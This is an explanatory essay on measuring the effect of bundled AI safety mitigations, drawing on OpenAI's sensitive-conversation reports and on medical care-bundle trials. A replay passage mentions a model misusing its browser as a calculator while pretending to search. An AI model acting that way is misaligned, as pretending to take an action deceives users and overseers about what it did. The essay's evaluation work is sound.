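Comparing the new system with the original run shows 81% fewer failures, but the true reduction is 50%. Failures on the test set would have fallen by 63% even if the developer had changed nothing. The developer would find the true reduction by running the old system again on the same prompts and comparing the new system with that run.

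Running the old system again removes the effect of luck, but the test is still biased if its prompts were chosen because the old system failed on them. Suppose the old system always fails on 300 prompts about one topic, and the new system always fails on 300 prompts about another. A test built from the old system's failures will show the failure rate dropping from 100% to 0% every time, although the two systems fail equally often. Testers can avoid this by choosing prompts without regard to how either system handled them.

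The same problem affects accounts that a developer puts under stricter safeguards after a bad month. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes a similar case in medicine, where a vendor enrols patients who have just had a heart attack and takes credit when their costs fall the next year. A control group guards against this mistake. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* reports a randomised trial of 800 patients with at least two recent hospital admissions, in which intensive support had no significant effect on readmissions over 180 days.

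Tests built from past failures can track live traffic only loosely. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the results with production rates of disallowed content across three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the production rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the evaluations correctly predicted the direction in only seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, for which the evaluations gave a failure rate of 0.0% every time.

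Even when results on the difficult prompts changed in the same direction as results in production, the size of the change could differ. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, disallowed self-harm replies fell by 72% on the difficult prompts, from 4.7% to 1.3%, but by only 26% in production, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000. The production figures are imprecise, since 3.7 per 100,000 in a sample of about 700,000 replies is only 26 cases. Still, a developer that relied on the difficult prompts alone would probably have overestimated the improvement.

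### OpenAI's October 2025 report

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a bundle with four main parts. The company retrained ChatGPT's default model (a version of GPT-5), rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The table shows how much undesired responses fell on each of OpenAI's three measures.

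| Measure | Comparison | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | After the changes, against the GPT-5 version of 15 August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings | New GPT-5 against GPT-4o, on difficult conversations | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated tests | New GPT-5 against the previous GPT-5, on difficult conversations | 89% | 61% | 94% |

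OpenAI reports the automated results as rates of compliance with its guidelines. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% on self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. The table lists these as failure rates so that all three rows use the same scale. For psychosis and mania, for example, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

Only the measure taken from production traffic can include the effect of the whole bundle. For self-harm, OpenAI credits both the improved model and additional safeguards for the fall in replies that don't follow the guidelines. But the measure covers only ChatGPT's replies, so it can't show whether anyone called a hotline. A break reminder can affect it only indirectly, for instance by cutting short the long conversations in which models tend to be less reliable. Rerouting could have a large effect because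 it changes which model answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how much of the fall came from rerouting.

Drift in measurement could also account for some of the change. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can alter its figures substantially.

**The clinicians' ratings** compare GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5 and leave out the rest of the bundle. GPT-4o is older than the August version of GPT-5, so the comparison covers everything that changed between those two models as well as the October retraining. If each step was an improvement, the clinicians should have found a larger fall than the automated tests did, but they found a smaller one on all three subjects.

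Part of the reason may be that the clinicians often disagreed. Any two of them reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time. As an invented example, suppose the true share of undesired replies fell from 50% to 10%, and each clinician independently misjudged 15% of replies. Two clinicians would then agree 74.5% of the time, and their ratings would show a fall from 50% to 22%, making an 80% reduction look like a 56% one. The clinicians and the automated graders may also have seen conversations of different difficulty. There may be a bias in the other direction too, because the network of clinicians who rated replies also wrote ideal replies for OpenAI, so the raters may have shared the idea of a good answer that the model was taught.

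OpenAI graded its automated tests using guidelines that also helped it train the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. It went back and ran the new tests on the August model, which should remove most of the effect of choosing cases that earlier models had failed by chance. But the tests still concentrate on the weaknesses of earlier models, so they probably exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use.

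The addendum's other results support this reading. On the two new tests, failures fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had when it launched the August model, failures fell by 47% and 44%. Nine more tests covered subjects that the mental health work did not target, such as hate, personal data and sexual content. Failures fell on eight of the nine, with a median reduction of about 26%. The October model was apparently safer in general, so some of its improvement on self-harm may not have come from the mental health work.

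All nine figures in the table show improvement, and it is hard to doubt that the October model handled these conversations better than the August one. The size of the improvement is much less certain. None of the figures isolates the effect of rerouting, hotline access or break reminders, or measures how often the model became needlessly cautious in ordinary conversations.

### Testing safety summaries separately

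*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) comes closer to testing a single component. It introduces safety summaries, which are short notes that a model writes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious risk. OpenAI compared responses in everyday chats with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. This comparison isolates the summaries, but it tests whether they make everyday chats worse and doesn't measure how much they improve safety.

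In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI credits these gains to its updates as a whole, which included new policies and training as well as the summaries of earlier conversations. In tests within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The summaries presumably contributed little there, so the training alone may produce large gains.

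OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rates. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 83% or from 20% to 28%, which would leave users with very different levels of protection. To measure what the summaries add, OpenAI could run the newly trained model with and without them on the same high-risk conversations, and publish both rates.

### What hospital care bundles show

Medical researchers have studied care bundles with both before-and-after comparisons and randomised trials, so their results give some idea of how far the weaker before-and-after design can mislead. A care bundle is a small set of practices, usually three to five, that staff carry out together for every eligible patient. *The effects of care bundles on patient outcomes* (Lavallée, Gray and colleagues, 2017) found 31 controlled before-and-after studies and six randomised trials, and pooled results from 29 of the before-and-after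 studies and five of the trials.

Bundles appeared to prevent about a third of bad outcomes in the before-and-after studies, where the relative risk was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.75). In the randomised trials they appeared to prevent almost none, with a relative risk of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.34).

The two groups of studies tested different bundles on different patients, so the gap between their results doesn't measure bias alone. The trials had only 2,049 participants in total, compared with 119,178 in the before-and-after studies. One trial, which stopped early after bad outcomes increased, probably had the most influence on the randomised result. Lavallée and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as very low. The gap is a good reason to distrust a 34% reduction from a before-and-after study, but it doesn't establish that the true reduction is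 3%.

Newer reviews confirm that the evidence is weak, but they don't always find the same gap. *Effect of care bundles for acute kidney injury* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 12 other studies, eight of them before-and-after comparisons. Across the studies that measured it, bundles reduced the odds of kidney injury by 29%. The randomised trials gave almost the same estimate, 30%, but the interval ran from a 57% reduction to a 15% increase. The review found no clear effect on deaths. *The effectiveness of care bundles for reducing caesarean section safely* found 17% lower odds of a caesarean with a bundle, and again rated the certainty as very low, largely because the studies were not randomised.

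*Multifaceted intervention to reduce haemodialysis catheter related bloodstream infections* (Kotwal, Cass and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of drift more directly, in a single trial. Each of 37 Australian kidney services introduced a bundle on one of three randomly assigned dates. Infections fell from 0.32 per 1,000 catheter days before the bundle to 0.24 after it, a reduction of 25%. But infections were already falling at services that had not yet started. After adjusting for time and for differences between services, Kotwal and colleagues estimated rates of 0.21 without the bundle and 0.29 with it. The apparent benefit disappeared, but the trial doesn't show that the bundle did harm, because the interval for the ratio of 1.37 (0.85 to 2.21) includes 1.

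The trial may also have missed a real benefit. Infections were much rarer than its designers expected. Many services also already followed parts of the bundle, so care was often similar with and without it. For example, only nine of the 37 had to introduce the special antimicrobial dressings.

Something similar may have happened in Matching Michigan, a programme to reduce bloodstream infections in English intensive care units. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections fell by 60% in adult units, though units differed widely in how they detected and reported them. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that observers found staff widely using the recommended practices in every unit they visited, including two that had not joined the programme.

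Organisations often test a remedy when concern about the problem is already growing, so places without the remedy improve too. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) call this pattern a "rising tide" in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*. AI developers are probably in the same position when they release safeguards against a harm that has been in the news. Users may have become more careful, and earlier fixes may already be taking effect.

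Randomised rollouts can also show that a bundle works. *The third Intensive Care Bundle with Blood Pressure Reduction* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested a bundle of treatments for bleeding in the brain at 121 hospitals. The treatments were rapidly lowering blood pressure, controlling blood sugar and fever, and reversing the effects of blood-thinning drugs. The odds of a worse outcome were 14% lower with the bundle, with a confidence interval from 3% to 24%.

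That trial measured the package as a whole, but the patient data give some clues about its parts. *Acute care bundles should be used for patients with intracerebral haemorrhage* (Parry-Jones, Järhult and colleagues, 2023) points out that fewer than 10% of patients needed treatment for fever and that blood sugar differed only slightly between the groups. These two components therefore probably contributed little. A developer can similarly check how often each safeguard acted. A filter that never blocked anything did not reduce harm by blocking, though it may have deterred attackers who knew about it.

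### Designs that account for drift

A better design estimates what the rate would have been in the same period without the bundle. The most direct design is a *randomised holdback*, in which the developer releases the bundle to most accounts but keeps a random minority on the old system for a while. Both groups are then exposed to the same news and season, and the same grader scores both. The developer has to run both systems at once and assign each account to one of them, so that a user doesn't switch between them.

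Measuring a change in a rare harm takes a lot of data. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed self-harm replies at a rate of about 5 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, a developer would have to grade about 940,000 replies from each group, and more if disallowed replies tend to cluster in the same accounts. Withholding a protection that people in danger need may also be hard to justify. Randomising each component separately, as in a factorial test, would show what each one does.

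A *staggered rollout* eventually gives everyone the bundle. The developer divides its accounts or markets into groups and randomises the order in which the groups get it. In the invented example below, harmful conversations per 10,000 are falling by 8 a month for other reasons, and the bundle prevents another 4.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, off | 28, on | 20, on | 12, on |
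| B | 40, off | 32, off | 20, on | 12, on |
| C | 40, off | 32, off | 24, off | 12, on |

Comparing groups within month 2 or month 3 gives the correct reduction of 4. The overall averages, 34.7 with the bundle off and 17.3 with it on, make the bundle appear to halve the rate because most of the "on" results come from later months, when the rate was lower anyway. Months 1 and 4 don't allow a comparison between "on" and "off" groups, but in real data they help show whether the groups differ for other reasons.

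*Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* recommends always adjusting for time in this design, even if the trend is not statistically significant. In its example, an intervention that seemed slightly helpful appeared slightly harmful after the adjustment, though the result was uncertain. A staggered rollout can also reveal regression to the mean. *Hotspotters Project* describes a planned trial in which patients who use care heavily wait two to eight months for extra support, so the researchers can see how much the patients' use falls before the support begins.

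Staggering the rollout of the whole bundle measures only the bundle's combined effect. To separate the components, the developer can introduce each one to the groups in its own random order. For example, rerouting might reach group A first and break reminders might reach group C first. The developer needs many more than three groups to do this reliably. The design also assumes that safeguards in one group don't affect outcomes in another, which is false if attackers move to accounts that don't have the safeguards yet.

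If everyone got the bundle on the same day, the developer can still use an *interrupted time series*. This design fits a trend to repeated measurements before the release and checks whether the later ones depart from it. A common model is

Y_t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × D_t + β3 × (t − T) × D_t + error,

where t is time, T is the release date, and D_t is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. β1 is the earlier trend, β2 the immediate jump, and β3 the change in slope. In the invented rollout above, a plain trend of −8 a month would produce no jump, so this model would not credit it to the bundle.

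Short series give imprecise estimates. *The effect of a pharmaceutical transitional care program on rehospitalisations* followed about 700 patients in total and estimated that unplanned returns to hospital jumped by 8.5 percentage points when the programme began, with an interval from a fall of 8.4 points to a rise of 25.5. More data would narrow the interval, but no amount of data from one product can separate the effect of a release from that of a news story or a new grader that arrived on the same day. A time series also can't separate the effects of components that started together. If the developer ships them several weeks apart, it can look for a jump at each date, provided each effect appears quickly and the measurements stay the same.

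OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 using *replay*, in which both systems respond to the same past conversations, so changes in users don't affect the comparison. Williams and colleagues had earlier checked the method against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

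Some forecasts were much worse. Replay predicted that, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay setup differed from the live product. A developer should therefore replay the conversations through both the old and the new system, instead of comparing the new system's replayed answers with the old system's live ones. Otherwise, a difference between replay and the live product can look like an effect of the bundle.

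Outsiders can also use replay, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 64% of the time. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current use.

A developer can replay the same conversation with any combination of the components to separate their effects on a single reply. Replay stops at that reply, so it can't show whether a person then takes a break. OpenAI also says replay can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

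| Design | What it requires | Can it separate components? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after | Measurements from two periods | No, and it can't separate the bundle from drift |
| Interrupted time series | Many measurements with a stable method, and no other change on the same date | Only if they start on different dates |
| Staggered rollout | Several groups, a random order and adjustment for time | Only if each has its own random order |
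| Randomised holdback | Both systems running at once, and enough accounts to detect rare harms | Yes, if the developer randomises each one |
| Replay through both systems | Stored conversations and a realistic copy of the product | Yes, for components that act on a single reply |

Evaluating a release like OpenAI's in October 2025 would require at least two of these designs. Replay could compare the August and October models on the same conversations, with and without rerouting. The effects of hotline access and break reminders depend on what people do next, so OpenAI would have to randomise them among live accounts and record whether people contacted a hotline or ended a long session.

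## Comparing systems with different bundles and reusing a result elsewhere

A developer can switch off its own bundle and see what changes. A buyer choosing between suppliers, or a regulator surveying an industry, has to compare different products with different bundles. An easy way to do this is to count each product's mitigations. If fewer attacks succeed against products with three mitigations than against products with two, a third mitigation seems to help.

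*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* shows why this reasoning can fail. It studies treatments that combine several components into one number, such as years of schooling, and finds that comparing one level with the next can mislead even when researchers assign the components at random.

### Why a count can mislead

A company that has a filter, safety training and a monitor can build three different systems with one mitigation and three with two. Comparing a two-mitigation system with a one-mitigation system is *congruent* if the larger bundle contains everything in the smaller one, as when comparing the filter and training with the filter alone. It is *incongruent* if the larger bundle lacks something the smaller one has, as when comparing the filter and monitor with training alone. Six of the nine possible pairs are congruent and three are incongruent.

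The paper's example uses homework, music lessons and sports. The version below uses mitigations instead, and all its numbers are invented except the pattern of 80% and 10% shares. Each share is a percentage of the systems with that number of mitigations.

| Configuration | Number of mitigations | Share of systems with that number | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Training | 1 | 80% | 20% |
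| Filter | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Monitor | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Filter and monitor | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Filter and training | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Training and monitor | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| All three | 3 | 100% | 10% |

Adding any component to any system in the table lowers its attack success rate, yet the average rate is 26% for systems with one mitigation and 35% for systems with two. This pattern could arise if companies that train their own models see no need for anything else, while companies that license a model they can't retrain add a filter and a monitor. It would appear without any confounding, even if all the products were equally easy to attack before mitigation.

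We can see where the 9-point rise comes from by pairing each of 100 hypothetical systems that have one mitigation with one of 100 that have two. However we pair them, the average difference within pairs is 9 points, because it equals the difference between the two group averages. Eighty of the one-mitigation systems have training, but only 20 of the two-mitigation systems do, so at least 60 of the training-only systems must be paired with a system that has a filter and a monitor but no training.

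So at least 60% of the weight falls on an incongruent comparison. The 60 incongruent pairs, in which attack success is 20 points higher with two mitigations, raise the average by 12 points. The other 40 pairs lower it by 3 points if they are all congruent.

Each incongruent pair can be broken into a sequence of smaller changes. We can get from training alone to the filter and monitor by adding the filter (20% to 15%), removing the training (15% to 50%), and adding the monitor (50% to 40%). The second step reverses one of the most useful changes in the table, adding training to a filter, so the 35-point benefit of that change enters the overall comparison with a *negative weight*, here −60%.

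The weights also aren't unique. If the three configurations at each level were equally common, average attack success would fall from 40% with one mitigation to about 23% with two. This 17-point drop equals both the average of the six congruent comparisons and the average of the three incongruent ones. Both interpretations therefore fit the data exactly, although only the congruent one is about adding a mitigation.

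Incongruent comparisons become more common as the number of components grows. Among all possible pairs of configurations whose counts differ by one, 3 of 15 are incongruent with three components, 24 of 56 with four, and 130 of 210 with five. The share grows even faster if components have several settings instead of just on and off. The problem disappears if every component has the same effect, or if every company adds components in the same order, so that each count means only one configuration.

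If any component is less common among systems with more mitigations, incongruent comparisons are unavoidable. In the example, the share of systems with training falls from 80% to 20% as the count rises from one to two. Passing this quick check doesn't guarantee that the comparison is sound, but an analyst who knows which components each system runs can calculate the smallest possible incongruent weight.

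### What happens in real data

The paper applies these ideas to 2019 data on 214 children of low socio-economic status from a survey of American children. The treatment is the total time each child spent per week on lessons, organised sports, volunteering, and programmes before and after school, measured in half-hour steps. The outcome is a score for social and emotional skills.

Incongruent comparisons make up at least 34–40% of the weight for the steps up to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 hours. They make up all of it for the step from 2.5 to 3 hours, because no child in the sample with 3 hours differed from a child with 2.5 hours only by an extra half hour of one of the activities.

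On average, scores were 0.040 standard deviations lower for each extra half hour. Using only congruent comparisons more than doubled this drop to 0.087, and changed the estimate at 2.5 hours from a rise of 0.103 to a fall of 0.237. The sample is small, and neither average differs clearly from zero. The paper makes no causal claim about the activities, because it doesn't adjust for differences between the children. But both averages come from the same children, so the example shows how much the choice of comparisons can change the result.

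### Better comparisons, with and without component data

An analyst who knows each system's components can restrict the analysis to congruent comparisons and give more weight to common configurations. By this method, adding a second mitigation in the invented example lowers attack success by about 9 points on average. Comparing systems by their number of mitigations gave a rise of 9 points, so leaving out the incongruent pairs reverses the conclusion.

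An analyst who knows only the counts can compare each group with systems that have no mitigations. Attack success is 34 points lower with one mitigation and 25 points lower with two. Each figure is the average effect of the configurations that companies use at that count. None of the weights in these averages can be negative, because there is only one way to have no mitigations and every other configuration adds mitigations to it. These figures don't measure the effect of adding a second mitigation, and subtracting one from the other brings back the original problem.

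This second method also requires enough comparable systems with no mitigations. Few commercial products will qualify, so a buyer usually has to ask suppliers what their bundles contain. A buyer who can run the same attacks against each product can learn which one resists them best without counting their mitigations, but not which component is responsible.

### When nobody recorded the versions

Sometimes even the supplier doesn't know which version of a safeguard was running. Two recent papers examine what statistical methods can recover when versions or components are unobserved, and the methods in both papers require strong assumptions.

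*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) studies *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that changes how much treatment people get but has no other connection with the outcome. Economists have used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of schooling on wages. For safeguards, an instrument might be a discount that leads companies to spend more on safety tools, if the discount is otherwise unrelated to attacks.

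Suppose the discount leads companies to spend $3 million more on filters and $1 million more on human review. Each million spent on filters cuts attack success by 2 points, and each million spent on review cuts it by 6 (these numbers are invented). The instrument gives an estimate of (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3 points per million. But a rule requiring companies to spend another million would cut attack success by 6 points if the money went to review and by 2 if it went to filters.

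The 3-point estimate is right for a planned policy mainly if every component has the same effect per unit of spending, or if the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. Tsao and colleagues consider the second case highly contrived, since it would take a remarkable coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument affects each component. Their results also assume that all effects are linear. Someone who sees only total spending generally can't test whether either case applies.

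Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, try to infer hidden versions of a treatment from outcomes. For example, if products with nominally the same bundle fall into two groups, one with much higher attack success than the other, the products may have two different versions of the bundle. A mixture-of-experts model estimates the probability that each unit received each version from the unit's outcome and background variables. The method then uses these probabilities to estimate the average outcome under each version.

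To interpret the results causally, the analyst must assume that:

- the data include everything that affects both the outcome and which treatment and version a unit gets;
- every kind of unit could have received every version;
- the statistical models have the right form;
- each group that the model finds corresponds to a real version, or to several versions with identical effects.

The last assumption is especially hard to justify for safeguards, because a group with high attack success might contain products that are easier to attack.

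The method can be inaccurate even when its assumptions hold. In simulations where the true difference between two versions was 1, the average estimate was below 0.2 with 500 units, 20 background variables and noisy outcomes. It rose to about 0.9 with 2,000 units, 10 variables and less noise. Yoshikawa and Kawano analysed 4,600 kindergarten pupils from a class-size experiment in Tennessee. They estimated average maths scores of 482 and 503 under two apparent versions of "small class", but the 95% intervals overlapped heavily (458 to 512 and 467 to 582), and the data couldn't show what the versions were. A developer can avoid these problems by recording the threshold and model version whenever a safeguard runs.

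### Predicting the effect in another product

*Transport* means using an effect estimated in one system or population to predict the effect in another. Hernán and VanderWeele's *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) considers transport for treatments that have many versions, such as "prevention of obesity", which people can carry out in different ways. The effect of such a treatment depends on how often each version is used, so it can differ between two populations even if the people in them are identical.

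Suppose a company has measured a filter bundle on its public chatbot and wants to use it in a coding assistant. The bundle has a strict and a lax version, and the company knows how much each version reduces the success rates of simple and skilled attacks. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Version | Cut for simple attacks | Cut for skilled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 points | 10 points |
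| Lax | 30 points | 0 points |

On the chatbot, 90% of attacks are simple, and 80% of each kind meet the strict version. The bundle therefore cuts attack success by 42 points overall. On the coding assistant, the company expects 40% of attacks to be simple and plans to use the strict version for only 25% of traffic. It can predict the new effect by *reweighting*:

predicted effect = Σ (effect of version k on attacks of kind c) × P\*(k | c) × P\*(c).

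The stars mean that the probabilities describe the new product. Here the sum is

0.25 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0) = 15.5 points.

Copying the chatbot's result would have overstated the effect almost threefold. Adjusting only for the different attacks would give 23 points, and adjusting only for the different versions would give 32, so the company needs to make both adjustments. VanderWeele and Hernan give identification results for effects under a chosen distribution of versions, which covers the adjustment for versions.

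*When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations*, a review of transport studies, lists *exchangeability* and *positivity* among the conditions these studies rely on. In this example, exchangeability means a given version has the same average effect on a given kind of attack in both products. Positivity means every combination of version and attack that matters in the new product also occurred in the old one.

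Positivity fails if the company retrains the filter to recognise malicious code, because the chatbot never ran that version, so the table has no row for it. Exchangeability fails if the coding assistant uses a model that already refuses most simple attacks, since this leaves the filter fewer attacks to stop. Collecting more data from the chatbot can't fix either problem.

When starting rates differ, researchers sometimes assume that a treatment changes risk by the same ratio everywhere. *Transporting*, a 2025 introduction to these methods, describes this approach. But the ratio can also differ between systems. For example, Anthropic's old browser safeguards cut Sonnet 4's attack success rate by a much larger fraction than Opus 4.5's.

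Reweighting also takes the mix of attacks as given, but attackers can change their methods once they meet the new product's defences. The prediction could then be badly wrong, because a safeguard such as Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model can work much less well against a different attacker.

### A sepsis protocol that stopped beating usual care

Doctors have faced the transport problem with a treatment bundle for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2001, Rivers and colleagues published a trial of *early goal-directed therapy* in patients with severe sepsis or septic shock, in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. For six hours, staff adjusted fluids, heart and blood-pressure drugs, and blood transfusions to reach set targets, including a target oxygen level in a large vein near the heart.

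The trial had 263 patients at a single American centre. According to *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*, 44.3% of patients died within 60 days with the protocol and 56.9% with usual care. The reduction in deaths in hospital was larger, at 16 percentage points. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* reports that international guidelines then adopted the protocol.

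Three larger trials later retested the protocol: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England. Together they enrolled 4,183 patients. In ProCESS, 21.0% of patients died with the protocol and 18.9% with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An analysis that pooled data on 3,723 patients from the three trials also found no reduction in deaths.

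One likely reason is that usual care had improved. *Recognizing and managing sepsis* explains that doctors in ProCESS recognised sepsis early and gave antibiotics before assigning patients to one of the three approaches. Patients then received an average of 4.3 to 5.3 litres of fluid by the sixth hour, depending on their group, which is close to the 4.9 litres that protocol patients received in the 2001 trial, although the trials may have counted fluid given before enrolment differently. ProCESS therefore estimated what the protocol adds to care that is already fast and intensive. Similarly, a test of filters on a safety-trained model estimates only what the filters add to the training.

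The lower death rate under usual care can't explain the whole change. In 2001, the protocol multiplied the risk of death by 44.3/56.9 ≈ 0.78. The same ratio in ProCESS would have lowered deaths from 18.9% to about 14.7%, a difference of 4 points. The pooled analysis was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of that size. The relative benefit therefore probably shrank as well, as we would expect if usual care by then included the most useful parts of the protocol.

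But other things changed at the same time. The protocol tells staff to treat patients until they reach the targets, so the care it produces depends on the patient. These are the figures for patients who received it:

| | 2001 trial | ProCESS | ARISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity score (APACHE II) | 21.4 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| Average blood lactate, mmol/l | 7.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Received a red-cell transfusion | 64.1% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
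| Received drugs to raise blood pressure | 27.4% | 54.9% | 66.6% |

Patients in the later trials seem to have been less ill in some respects, since high lactate is a sign of more dangerous sepsis. They also received a different version of the treatment, with far fewer transfusions and more blood-pressure drugs. *Early goal-directed therapy* lists the severity of illness, fluids given before randomisation and the overall death rate as reasons to be cautious when comparing ProCESS and ARISE with the 2001 trial.

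Even the patients' starting condition is hard to compare. The first recorded oxygen levels in the vein were higher in the later trials, which could mean that the patients were healthier or that treatment had already raised the levels. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* points out that the 2001 trial measured these levels at baseline, while the later ones first measured them after randomisation. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit in the 2001 trial, because it was small.

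Better usual care therefore plausibly explains much of the difference, but the four trials can't show exactly how much. Finding out would require giving some of today's patients the usual care of 2001, which would be unethical. AI developers can make this kind of comparison more easily if they keep their old models and safeguards, because they can then test a new bundle against both the old baseline and the current one. If the bundle still works on the old system but adds nothing to the new one, the improved baseline explains the difference.

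ProCESS also aimed to find out whether every part of the original protocol was necessary (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015, *Management of septic shock*). One group therefore received a simpler protocol, without the catheter that the original required for measuring oxygen. Death rates in the three groups ranged from 18% to 21%, so requiring the catheter had no apparent benefit. The comparison can't show whether early antibiotics helped, because all three groups received them.

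### Which parts of the bundle tracked survival

In 2013, New York State began requiring hospitals to follow protocols for sepsis. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) used records of 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals to study how delays in different parts of the treatment related to deaths. The protocols included a three-hour bundle, in which staff take a blood culture to identify the infection, measure lactate and give antibiotics. A separate six-hour bundle included rapid fluids for patients with low blood pressure or high lactate.

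| What was delayed | Change in odds of death per hour of delay | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the three-hour bundle | +4% | +2% to +5% |
| Antibiotics | +4% | +3% to +6% |
| Blood culture | +4% | +2% to +6% |
| Completing the fluids | +1% | −1% to +2% |

Delaying the blood culture was associated with as large an increase in deaths as delaying antibiotics, even though taking a culture doesn't treat an infection. The results for measuring lactate were similar to those for the culture. The protocols required staff to take the culture before giving antibiotics, so a late culture often meant late antibiotics. Delays in both might also be signs of an overstretched emergency department. The table alone therefore doesn't establish that antibiotics save lives or that fluids can wait.

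The weak result for fluids is ambiguous too. Doctors may give fluids fastest to the patients who look most likely to die, which would hide some of the benefit. Seymour and colleagues adjusted for many measures of illness, but hospitals did not randomise the delays. They calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain the three-hour bundle's result only if it raised the odds of death by more than 35% and was at least twice as common among patients whose bundle finished an hour later.

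A study of a one-hour bundle under the same state mandate seems to give more support to the bundle as a whole. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* reports that completing a blood culture, antibiotics and fluids within an hour was associated with 41% lower odds of death (95% interval 7% to 62%). Antibiotics alone were associated with 22% lower odds, with an interval from 45% lower to 12% higher. The intervals overlap too much to establish that the blood culture and fluids helped.

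An AI developer's logs can mislead in the same way. A monitor's flags may arrive late mostly when the servers are busy, which may also be when filters fail and more attacks succeed. The logs would then make slow flagging look harmful even if nobody acts on the flags. Delaying the monitor at random for some traffic would show whether its speed matters.

### The evidence each decision needs

Reusing a result is riskiest when a developer moves a bundle to a new model, but even then the old data can help plan a test. In the coding-assistant example, the company predicted a cut of 15.5 points. If half of the attacks succeed without the bundle, running about 730 separate attacks with it and 730 without it would measure the cut to within about 5 points. A result near 42 or near 0 would show that the prediction had left out something important, such as a difference in how the two models refuse requests.

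The table lists the evidence needed for this decision and three others. For all four decisions, the developer should also measure how often the system refuses harmless requests.

| Decision | Comparison to make | Other evidence needed | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the whole bundle | The assembled stack against the current product, or against no mitigations if that is the real alternative | The remaining rate of harm; attacks that adapt to the full stack | A large percentage reduction, or separate scores for each component |
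| Remove a part | The full bundle against the same bundle without that part | A test without both parts if another may do the same job; a clear rule for what replaces the missing part | The part's effect when used alone, or its correlation with good outcomes |
| Retune a part | The same stack at the old and new settings | Results for each setting on the same attacks; a record of which setting ran | An average over products with different settings |
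| Move the bundle to another model | The new model with the bundle and without it | The new mix of versions, users and attacks; a fresh attempt to break the whole system | The effect on the old model, even after reweighting |
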